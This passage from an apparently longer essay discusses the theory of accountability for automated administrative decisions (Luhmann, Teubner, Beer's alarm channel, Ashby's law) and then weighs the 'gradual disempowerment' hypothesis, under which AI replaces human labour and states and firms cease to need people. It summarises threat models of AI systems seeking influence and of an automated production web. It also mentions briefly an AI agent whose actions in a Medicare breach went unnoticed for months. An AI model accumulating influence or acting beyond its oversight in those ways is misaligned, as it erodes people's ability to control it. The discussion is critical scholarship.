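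The theory also provides no way to measure the formula's accuracy. An assessor who listened carefully and explained her decision could still place people at the wrong level more often than the software does. Habermas also treats the administration as a single system, which leaves little room for conflict within it, such as the objection by one of the tool's designers to the way officials had made its output binding. Honneth's second model, in which groups fight over rules and power, describes that conflict better.

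Fraser's objection applies here too. If the funding level is too low, a daughter may have to cut her paid hours to wash and feed her mother. If she already does this work, the formula may count her mother's needs as met. The state's calculation would then rely on unpaid labour in the family, which is easy to overlook in a theory that puts families and administrations on opposite sides.

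## Luhmann, Beer and the limits of steering an organisation from outside

Luhmann doubted that public argument could steer an administration because he thought an administration consists of communication, rather than of officials, as most people would say. *System as Difference* (Luhmann, 2006), a transcribed lecture, argues that a single kind of operation defines a system, and that in social systems this operation is communication.

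### Communications and decisions

Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in *Unlocking Luhmann*, divide a communication into three selections: information, utterance and understanding. When a man tells his wife that it is raining, he selects the information and a way of uttering it. She understands him when she distinguishes the fact from his reason for mentioning it, perhaps that he would rather stay at home. Communication takes place even if she guesses the reason wrongly. A rumbling stomach communicates nothing in this sense, because nobody holds it responsible for choosing to speak.

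Each communication in a couple's conversation is over at once, so the conversation lasts only if they keep replying to each other. Luhmann borrowed a term from biology, autopoiesis, for systems that produce their own elements in this way. The couple's private thoughts belong to the conversation's environment, meaning everything outside it.

The communications that matter in an organisation are decisions. A bank's credit committee sets a limit, a branch manager approves a loan within it, and a collections team later decides what to do about missed payments. Each treats earlier decisions as given. The bank's rules, reporting lines and the people in its posts narrow what anyone can decide next. In *How the Law Thinks*, the legal scholar Gunther Teubner concludes that organisations consist of decisions, not individuals.

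Baraldi and colleagues add that people under pressure to decide often avoid appearing to be the decision-maker by doing what others expect or passing the matter on. Software makes this easier, because an official can pass the matter to a program and never have it returned.

### How a firm registers a fine

Operational closure is Luhmann's claim that a social system responds to its surroundings only in its own terms. Suppose a regulator fines an insurer £2 million for refusing claims that nobody had read, and calls the refusals a betrayal of sick people. The finance department records the fine under "penalties" but has nowhere in the accounts to record the criticism. The directors compare the £2 million with the £5 million a year they save on claims staff and keep the process as it is.

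A claims manager may feel ashamed when she reads the regulator's words. In Luhmann's theory, her shame belongs to her mind and affects the insurer only if she raises it and her colleagues treat it as a reason for a decision. She will probably have more effect by reporting an 8 per cent rise in complaints than by saying that the process is wrong.

Luhmann thought each large area of society used its own two-sided code. The economy distinguishes payment from non-payment, the law distinguishes legal from illegal, and science distinguishes true from untrue. A firm deals with several codes, so an insurer may record a fine as a payment while its lawyers record it as a precedent. Outside criteria can influence decisions without replacing the code. For instance, a laboratory may choose an experiment because it is cheaper, but that does not make the result true.

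A closed organisation can therefore still respond to outside pressure. A fine of £8 million from the regulator would probably change the directors' minds, but they would still choose how to respond. They might hire claims staff, raise premiums or write more careful refusal letters. Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, argues that legislators wrongly assume that a goal leads directly to a rule, and the rule to changed behaviour. In his view, the law only stimulates an organisation's internal processes, which outsiders cannot control.

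Robodebt fits this description well, since Human Services treated each adverse tribunal ruling as a mistake in one person's file. But the theory also fits the end of the scheme, when the government's own lawyers turned a court challenge into advice that officials acted on. A theory that can explain both the years of resistance and the sudden change does little to predict which one a given lawsuit will produce. Besio (2011), in *Inside Organizations and Out*, makes the related complaint that systems theory lacks a method for guiding empirical research.

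### Law that shapes procedures

Teubner wanted lawmakers to work with closure. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), he proposed "reflexive law", which shapes how an organisation decides but leaves the outcome open. His clearest example is collective bargaining, where the law settles who may negotiate and by what procedure, while employers and unions settle the wage.

An ordinary rule might cap the share of claims the insurer can refuse. A reflexive rule might instead require a committee that includes policyholders to examine refused claims every quarter and record whether the process should continue. The insurer's own committee would then have to make a decision about the regulator's concern. Teubner hoped such structures would make institutions "sensitive to the outside effects" of pursuing their own goals.

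Teubner also thought that giving weaker parties a voice fails when the stronger side has enough power and information to resist. Consumer organisations have done less well than trade unions, and the policyholders on the insurer's committee would know only what the insurer showed them. He suggested that courts could sometimes compensate by applying broad standards such as good faith, but this would bring back some of the outside control he wanted to reduce.

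The German article *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* points out a further difficulty within the theory, which is that law is itself a closed system and closed systems can regulate only themselves. It also discusses the problem of evasion. A court might check that the insurer's committee met four times and kept minutes, while the insurer made sure the committee never saw a difficult file.

The sociologist Erhard Blankenburg attacked the evidence for Teubner's proposal. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism* he warned against applying a theory made for one level, such as the moral growth of individuals, to another, such as the development of law. Teubner himself had called his result a hypothesis that needed strong empirical testing. His examples show that legislators can regulate procedures, but not that organisations treat people better as a result.

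### Esposito's extension to algorithms

If a communication is complete when the receiver understands it, the sender does not need a mind. The sociologist Elena Esposito, a co-author of *Unlocking Luhmann*, builds on this point in *Artificial Communication?* (2017), where she argues that algorithms work better when their designers try to reproduce the ability to communicate rather than human thought. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains that, on Esposito's account, readers find a program's answers neither fully predictable nor random, so they interpret the answers and respond much as they would to a human partner.

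For example, an applicant who receives a computer-written refusal from a bank wonders why and writes an appeal. Inside the bank, a manager takes the program's score as given, and the collections team later takes the manager's decision as given. The chain of decisions continues although no person made the first one. Luhmann's theory explains how an office can replace many of its clerks with software and carry on almost as before, which is hard to explain with theories centred on people.

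According to Baraldi and colleagues, an organisation's decisions always have to be attributed to a member. When a program makes the selection, the bank still has to name someone, usually the loan officer who signed. This attribution lets work continue whether or not the officer could have changed the decision, so a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it.

Fenoglio objects that Luhmann and Esposito leave out norms. They explain how a program's sentence enters a conversation, but not what makes it justified or who must answer for it. In Fenoglio's account, only the human participants can take on a commitment and bear the consequences of breaking it, however capable the program becomes. This is persuasive about who can answer for a decision, but an institution can still put an accountability sink between them and the applicant, so that nobody does.

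### Persons and responsibility

Luhmann's theory is weakest in cases of wrongdoing. It can describe how an organisation assigns blame, but it can't establish whether the person blamed deserves it. The Post Office attributed shortfalls in its accounts to sub-postmasters and based further decisions on this attribution for years. The attribution was often false, and the theory does not explain why that matters.

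Individuals can also change what an organisation does. Two officials misled others about Robodebt. Different people in the same posts, under the same rules and savings targets, might have told the truth and ended the scheme early. Luhmann can allow for this, because he counts the people in posts among the things that shape decisions. But he then treats an official's honesty as one more characteristic of the post-holder, while a forum holding her to account needs to know whether she lied.

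### Can code bind before anyone interprets it?

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes institutions for "agent societies", in which AI agents with different owners find each other and trade over the internet. In Ruan's design, as in Parsons's theory, shared values constrain political rules, which in turn constrain economic activity. If Luhmann is right, this cannot work, because participants in a market will treat any value or rule only as a matter of paying or not paying.

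Ruan answers that code can enforce a rule before anyone has a chance to translate it. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, a rule can be part of the program that carries out payments. If that program rejects every transfer above £10,000, an owner cannot make a larger one and treat a fine as a cost, as the insurer did.

This is correct but incomplete, and it does not require a blockchain. In the 2010 flash crash, the exchange's five-second pause stopped trading in the E-mini regardless of what traders thought of it. At Knight Capital, an automatic block tied to the account's $2 million position limit could have stopped the faulty orders while the losses were still small.

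But the reply answers a narrower claim than Luhmann's. His theory does not deny that an outside limit can stop an organisation from acting, as a power cut can, without changing how it makes decisions. People still interpret the rule before it becomes code, as the council team did when it turned "lives alone" into a test of the register. A program can reject transfers over £10,000, but it cannot reject unfair ones until somebody has defined unfairness in terms of the available data. People also interpret the limit once it is in place, and an owner who wants to move £30,000 may send it in three parts or use another network. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that a platform can set rules for the agents it hosts, whereas independent agents on the open internet share no rules or means of settling disputes.

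Ruan concedes much of this. The paper lists sixteen institutions that an agent society should have and classes only six as enforceable by code. The four concerned with values, including moral standards and ultimate commitments, depend on human judgement, and these would determine what the code should forbid. The argument also describes a proposed design more than an existing system. The agent network Ruan examined had at most 19 per cent of the functions on the paper's checklist.

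Technical limits are most useful for simple harms that someone can specify in advance, such as an oversized trading position or payment. A wrongful refusal of care is harder to specify, so the people who write the test for it have to settle the dispute over which refusals are wrongful.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby gave a different reason why control from outside is difficult, and his can be put in numbers. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he argued that a regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep an outcome steady, needs as many distinguishable responses as the disturbances demand. He called this the law of requisite variety. A simplified form is

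H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator)

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and *n* equally likely possibilities have log₂ *n* bits.

Suppose a benefits office receives 64 equally likely types of case, or 6 bits of uncertainty. An official can approve, refuse, ask for documents or refer the case to a specialist. These four responses can remove at most 2 bits, so at least 4 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome, equivalent to 16 equally likely results.

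The formula assumes that, under any one response, different types of case lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knew the response and the outcome could then work out the type of case, so the two together must contain at least the 6 bits that identify it. The response contributes at most 2 bits, so the outcome must contain at least 4.

An official who has four possible responses but nearly always gives the same one contributes much less. If she approves 97 per cent of cases and uses each of the other three responses for 1 per cent, her responses contain only about 0.24 bits, so at least 5.76 bits remain.

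The assumption is often wrong in a way that helps the office. If the 64 types fall into four groups, and one response produces the right result for everyone in a group, four responses are enough. The office therefore needs to count only the differences that call for different treatment, though no office has a complete list of them. The 4 bits are also a minimum, since an official who cannot tell the cases apart will do worse. Bits do not measure harm, because the same amount of uncertainty may concern a family's rent or the date on a letter.

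Given these limits, the law is more useful for examining an institution than for measuring one. An office can add responses, for instance by giving officials more discretion. It can also make cases look simpler with a four-box form, but the people who fill it in will still differ. A regulator that can only warn, fine or close a firm has few responses to thousands of possible practices. This supports Teubner's idea of requiring the firm to regulate itself, since its own staff can respond in many more ways if they have a reason to.

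### Beer's model and its alarm channel

Stafford Beer, on whose work Davies drew for *The Unaccountability Machine*, turned Ashby's law into a plan for organisations. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he set out five functions that an organisation needs to be viable, by which he meant able to survive in changing surroundings. In a benefits agency, they might look like this:

1. Operations: local offices decide claims and pay benefits.
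2. Coordination: shared schedules and records stop two offices from demanding the same debt.
3. Control: managers divide staff and money among the offices, and auditors visit without warning to check what the managers hear.
4. Intelligence: a team watches for changes outside, such as new laws or more irregular work.
5. Policy: a board settles what the agency is for and resolves conflicts between present operations and future needs.

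Each local office should contain the same five functions on a smaller scale. It can then solve most problems itself and refer only the rest to the level above, so that ten board members do not face 10,000 decisions a day.

Each manager who summarises a problem can leave out the embarrassing part. Beer therefore added an alarm channel that bypasses the managers. He called it "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The benefits agency could track the share of appeals that overturn debts for the same reason. If the share passed 5 per cent and the debt division did not bring it down within four weeks, a warning would go straight to the board. The board would then learn about claimants' experience without relying on the division that caused the problem.

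Beer tried to build something similar in Chile, where he worked for Salvador Allende's government from 1971. In Project Cybersyn, state factories sent production figures by telex, and software looked for unusual changes. A factory had a set time to solve a problem before the warning went to the next level. Beer also wanted to give citizens a simple meter to show how content they were. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge how well the full design worked.

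The alarm threshold is difficult to set. If it is so low that each of 200 local offices triggers one alarm a week, the board receives 40 every working day and may handle them as hurriedly as an overloaded reviewer handles her cases. If it is too high, the bad treatment of a small group of people will never trigger an alarm.

A more basic weakness is that an alarm can inform managers without making them act. Staff and lawyers warned Robodebt's managers, who had strong reasons to ignore the warnings. An organisation can also be viable in Beer's sense while treating people unjustly, as long as those people cannot threaten its survival. Almost any organisation can be described in terms of the five functions, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model.

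### Three remedies for one bad rule

The earlier example of a benefits program that treats a blank income field as a failure to prove low income shows how Habermas, Luhmann and Beer differ.

| | What has gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Habermas** | Officials did not have to justify the rule to the people it affects | A public hearing before launch, and a right to challenge the rule in court |
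| **Luhmann** | Criticism from outside has not become a reason in the agency's own decisions | A duty on the agency to decide regularly whether to keep the rule, with the results of appeals in front of it |
| **Beer** | Managers filtered out the news that the rule causes wrong refusals | An automatic alarm to the board when appeals overturn many refusals of the same kind |

Luhmann diagnosed problems more than he proposed solutions, so the remedy in his row is partly inferred. Teubner finds in Luhmann's work the idea that each system must restrain itself enough for other systems to cope with its effects. Teubner thinks this brings Luhmann close to Habermas, because an organisation can examine itself only if its procedures make people inside it argue about what it does. But Luhmann and Habermas disagree about why such procedures matter. For Habermas, they matter because claimants are owed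 reasons. On Luhmann's view, a hearing matters to the agency only if it affects later decisions, and he would not be surprised if it changed nothing.

Beer's alarm has an advantage over a hearing when nobody outside the agency knows the rule exists, because each successful appeal still adds to the count. But the alarm depends on people appealing, so the agency would also need to check a random sample of refusals. Of the three remedies, only Habermas's gives claimants a right they can enforce against a board that ignores the alarm.

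The remedies work better together. By the end of 2017, an alarm could have alerted the heads of Human Services that the tribunal kept rejecting averaging. A duty to review the method would have required a named official to record why the department was still using it, and a court or parliament could have demanded that record. Officials willing to mislead the Ombudsman might have lied in the record too, but they would have had to do so under their own names at each review.

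## Whether whole economies and states could stop depending on people

A hearing, a duty of review or an alarm can correct a benefits agency only while the agency depends on officials to run it, taxpayers to fund it and voters to keep its minister in office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step as AI replaces their participation across whole societies. No program would have to seize power, and each firm or ministry might have a sensible reason for each step.

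### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether a single program or a whole economy, gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
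3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, as when a rich industry buys influence over its regulator.
6. If enough systems drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

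Explicit control consists of deliberate acts. Implicit control comes from being needed, and people often exercise it without meaning to. The clerk in the earlier example, who could refuse to cancel a thousand pensions, has some implicit control even if she never refuses.

Implicit control can make even a selfish ruler useful to her subjects. Suppose each £1 she spends on schools raises people's later wages by £4, and she takes 30 per cent of wages in tax. She gets £1.20 back, so she pays for schools whether or not anyone can vote her out. If AI does most skilled work and the same teaching raises wages by only £2, she gets back 60p, so she will keep paying for schools only if somebody can make her.

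Explicit control partly depends on implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the tools people use deliberately, but a strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace. Workers who become easy to replace could therefore keep the legal right to strike but lose most of the bargaining power it gave them.

Being needed does not always protect people. Slave plantations depended entirely on enslaved people, who had little influence because their owners could use violence to stop them from withholding their labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have committed terrible crimes while relying on human participation, and argue only that this reliance set limits. They also say that implicit control is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of people's present influence comes from it.

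### An economy with little human work

According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues use, workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people other work. The hypothesis assumes that AI will eventually do most of that other work too, and much of the argument fails if it does not.

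Firms have several incentives to use AI instead of people. A company can copy a program in minutes but needs years to train an engineer. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers, but not for software. A firm that has a person check every purchase may lose business to one that doesn't, the same pressure that led both lenders in the earlier game to drop review.

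The change can start before AI is able to do the work, because institutions act on what they expect. If an accountancy firm expects AI to do its junior work in five years, it may stop hiring trainees now. Ten years later, it would have few senior accountants who could check the AI or take over from it.

People could lose influence in such an economy while becoming richer. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60. AI raises income to 500, but the workers' share falls to 15 per cent. They earn 75, a quarter more than before, but decide how to spend only 15 per cent of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated firms outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford food or rent even though the economy is growing.

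Economists have a standard reason, called comparative advantage, to doubt that human work would disappear. Even if AI did every task better, its owners would use their limited computing capacity where it earned most and leave other tasks to people. People would therefore still have paid work, but their wages might be too low to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for £2, few employers will pay a person more than that.

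### Who would own the machines

In the example above, the other 425 goes to the owners of the AI systems. If those owners are people, people still decide how to spend it, and the problem is inequality between people. A retired bus driver could become richer if his pension fund owns shares in automated firms.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many landowners stayed rich, so the example supports a relative loss of power better than an absolute one. The landowners also lost power to other people, who had a legal right to own factories. Software generally has no such right, though the memberless company that Bayern proposed would come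 close to giving it one.

Shareholders can also lose practical control of a firm while keeping their shares. If automated firms make thousands of investment decisions an hour, shareholders may still be able to collect dividends and replace the directors, but without understanding what the old or the new directors have done. Most people own few shares or none, so they would depend on the state to redistribute the income.

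### A state that needs fewer taxpayers and soldiers

Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff their offices, courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken each of these needs. A state could raise its money from AI companies. It could use software to draft laws and decide cases, and it could replace police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order, with automated surveillance and weapons.

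Officials would have ordinary reasons to accept these changes. Software may be cheaper and more consistent than clerks, and it does not take bribes. A government may also fear that a rival state will automate its army first. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and co-authors (2024), who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, "whether or not it is good for people". On this view, a parliament that wanted to keep human officers might still replace them if it believed a neighbouring state had already done so.

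Elections could continue even as a state stopped depending on people. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and voters would choose between ministers who had received much the same advice. This resembles, on the scale of a whole government, Niu's account of officials who keep the right to sign decisions that software has mostly determined.

The loss can also spread between the economy and the state. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money lobbying for looser rules, which would help them earn more. Tobacco companies similarly used their money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. The loss can also spread through culture. If AI systems write most of the news and are many people's closest companions, they may affect what people want from their governments.

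A government could make up for lost wages by taxing automated firms and paying everyone an income, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people's economic security would now rest on their control of the state, and AI may be weakening that control too.

Today's pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live mainly on state pensions, yet they have considerable political influence because they vote in large numbers. Explicit control, such as voting, can evidently protect people who no longer work. But the state still depends on the workers around them, who hope for pensions themselves, so pensioners' position may not show how a whole population without work would fare.

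### How far the comparison with oil states holds

A "rentier state" is a country whose government gets its income mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments listen less to taxpayers when they need them less. Such a government can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, while people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say.

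*Position* (2026) applies the comparison directly in its case for taxing AI use. It argues that if states come to live on taxes from AI capital, they will lose their reason to look after citizens, so they should pass a "token tax" before this happens. Acting early makes sense, but a successful token tax would itself create the dependence on AI revenue that the paper warns about. It would protect citizens only if the law also gave them a firm claim on the money, for example through equal payments that a minister could not cancel.

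Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries more authoritarian. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study of countries over long periods and reported no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to have this effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder moves to democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives therefore seem to matter a great deal, which gives some hope for countries that already have strong parliaments and courts.

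The comparison with oil may overstate AI's effect through tax revenue alone, because an oil company can sell its whole output abroad, whereas many AI companies need customers at home who have money to spend. But it may understate AI's effect on implicit control, because oil replaces only taxpayers, while AI could also replace workers and soldiers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, which deprived the Shah's government of its main income. The following February, the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. A government with automated oil fields and an automated army would have faced neither problem.

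### The ascended economy, measurable goals and the production web

Parts of the argument appeared earlier, in Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex blog post *Ascended Economy?*, which imagines an economy that no longer serves any human purpose. Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces its inventor and chief executive with algorithms and its workers with robots, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. It ends up selling batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated firms, in an economy that still grows but benefits hardly anyone.

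Alexander described two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without a human customer. But he doubted that anyone would build such a loop on purpose, because somebody has to invest in the first firm, and firms exist to satisfy demand that eventually leads back to people. He thought a loop might still arise by accident, as when two pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies above $20 million.

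Alexander also thought that a long chain of firms might lose track of what its human customers want. Suppose a hundred firms separate a mine from the people it serves, and each passes on 99 per cent of what the next one wants. About 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100) would survive the whole chain. This assumes that the errors add up instead of cancelling out, but complaints from real customers might stop them from adding up. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought AI would change the world before such an economy had time to form.

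In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained how institutions could drift while appearing to succeed. He argued that machine learning will make people much better at getting "what we can measure". A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, either by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. Robodebt's managers made a similar mistake with much simpler software when they measured completed reviews and money saved. Christiano also worried that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, but the version described by Kulveit and colleagues does not require such systems.

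Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, shifted attention from the individual system to competition between firms. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or program causes it. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whoever carries out its parts, as an arms race may continue after an election. In Critch's "production web", automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can agree deals faster. Together they eventually produce everything they need and no longer have a commercial reason to protect people. Such outcomes are the problem of many hands on a much larger scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class them as systemic risks, for which so many actors share responsibility that ordinary ways of holding anyone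 to account no longer work.

Companies could stop serving people even if their software faithfully followed the shareholders' wishes, because firms that pay nothing to people may outgrow the rest. This is the best answer to critics who suspect that this scenario assumes badly designed software. Suppose two equally large firms both earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a fifth of its earnings to its shareholders and so grows at 8 per cent. After 50 years, the first has grown to about 117 times its original size and the second to about 47 times, so the second firm's share of their combined size has fallen from a half to 29 per cent.

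But the second firm's shareholders also receive dividends about 47 times as large as at the start. Reinvestment alone therefore leads to relative disempowerment. For people to starve, the larger firm would also have to buy up what they need or take it by force, and a working legal system could prevent at least the use of force.

Critch himself is much more pessimistic. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, mostly between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and neither the production web nor the reinvestment arithmetic gives a probability.

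### Kasirzadeh's accumulation of separate harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but in hers the cause is accumulated damage to society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "Perfect Storm" scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each weaken society a little. The harms gradually combine until an event that a healthier society would have survived sets off a collapse. For example, a country might cope with a large cyberattack when people trust official announcements, but not after years of convincing fake ones.

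Under Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis, institutions could keep working smoothly while people lost influence over them. The two accounts call for different warning signs. A register of AI accidents might reveal the accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes, but a country could have few accidents and still be handing over more and more of its decisions to AI. A country could also suffer accumulating harms and a loss of human influence at the same time, since a government that had automated most of its offices might have few people left to manage a crisis.

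### Jedlička's case for resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, though people have often fought over new technology. For instance, if firms replace workers, the workers may organise and win a law that slows further replacement.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, US screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a political camp to defend it. People who have lost work or independence because of AI may form an opposing camp if governments do nothing to make up for those losses.

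How people interpret events can matter as much as the events themselves. A sound bank may fail if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Voters who blame AI for job losses may demand limits on it, even if employers' bad decisions caused the losses. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for when the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to change how people develop or govern the technology. A warning about disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

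He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and political systems, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. People in one country could then see what had happened in another.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline will be smooth everywhere, but the examples don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, which is implicit control. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to argue that automated surveillance and policing could stop it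 before it became a threat.

Jedlička concedes that his mechanisms are not a method for predicting the future. He also thinks that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power.

Simulations cannot yet settle the disagreement. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that, within 15 to 20 years, loses the human skill it needs to recover. With rules that let people contest decisions, the loss takes between 25 and 35 years. But Sahoo builds in a threshold below which skill cannot recover, and feedback that pushes skill towards that threshold. A model in which failures led voters to demand more human officials might produce the opposite result.

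### What current figures measure

The share of income that goes to workers is the easiest indicator to find. Kulveit and colleagues treat the US share as stable, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for American business has fallen since about 2000. The fall began long before today's AI, and economists also attribute it to causes such as foreign competition and the growth of very large firms. Rising wages would not be conclusive either. In the simulations behind one of Kulveit and colleagues' diagrams, wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

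Surveys can count how many firms use AI agents or automated decisions, as one cited by the ICO did for UK businesses. These counts measure adoption, but they treat an agent that books meeting rooms the same as one that chooses suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Firms would have to report these honestly and use a common rule for deciding whether a decision counts as AI's when a director signs a recommendation she has barely read.

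AI companies might provide the earliest evidence because they can use their own systems first. They could count how much code their agents write or how many experiments the agents run, but a more useful measure of control would be how long staff take to notice and stop an agent that does something it should not. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI learned only in August what its agent had done in June, though one incident does not establish a trend.

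Researchers have also looked for disempowerment in people's conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for their potential to distort people's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

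Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, which suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor safeguard. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Either can happen without the other, since a person who relies on an assistant to write her messages may still be able to vote or go on strike, and a careful user who doesn't rely on one may still lose her job to it.

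These figures measure delegation, which can happen without loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A city that automates all its parking fines but could return to manual decisions next month has lost little control. A city that automates only half of them but has dismissed everyone who knew the rules may be worse off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that, even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It suggests that they may later be able to detect it by following the same institutions over many years.

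### What would make the hypothesis more or less likely

Almost any news could seem to fit the hypothesis unless predictions are made in advance. For example, unemployment could count as absolute disempowerment and prosperity as relative disempowerment. The following observations would help to distinguish the hypothesized disempowerment from ordinary automation.

| | More likely if | Less likely if |
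|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Pay and bargaining power fall across most occupations, including new ones | People keep moving into work that employers cannot easily automate |
| **Firms** | Automated firms trade mainly with each other, and owners fail when they try to change what the firms do | Owners and customers continue to redirect highly automated firms |
| **States** | Governments that rely more on AI revenue ignore voters more than similar governments do | Such governments remain as responsive as before |
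| **Resistance** | Strikes, lawsuits and elections stop changing how institutions use AI | They continue to work even where AI does most of the job |
| **Competition** | Countries that keep human officials fall behind and then give them up | Those countries keep pace, or agree common limits with their rivals |

Failed attempts to return decisions from AI to people would be especially informative, because they would help show whether people had lost the ability to regain control as well as their present influence. Amsterdam's withdrawal of its welfare algorithm counts slightly against the hypothesis, though the city had only run a pilot and still had its caseworkers. A harder test would be for a tax office that had used AI for ten years to process a thousand ordinary returns without it. If many offices in different countries could no longer do this, and could not rebuild the skill even when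 their governments ordered them to, the hypothesis would be much more credible.

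## What the law requires of automated decisions and how it is enforced

The law can require institutions to have people decide cases, as long as they still employ people who can. Since 1978, French law has barred public offices and firms from judging a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile. The EU's version of the rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

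### Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan is usually significant enough to qualify, but choosing which advertisement a person sees generally isn't. The right applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

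Under the article's three exceptions, an institution may decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent has to be freely given, so a driver who must tick a box before he can work has probably not consented freely. An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

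Other articles of the GDPR require the institution to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### The token human step

The word "solely" leaves an obvious way around the rule. A bank that refuses 500 loan applicants a day could have an employee spend five seconds signing each refusal, which would take about 42 minutes, and then claim that a human made every decision. If a court accepts the claim, Article 22 does not apply, and the plumber who was refused a van loan in the earlier example cannot use it to contest the result. She could then have weaker rights than if no employee had reviewed the refusal.

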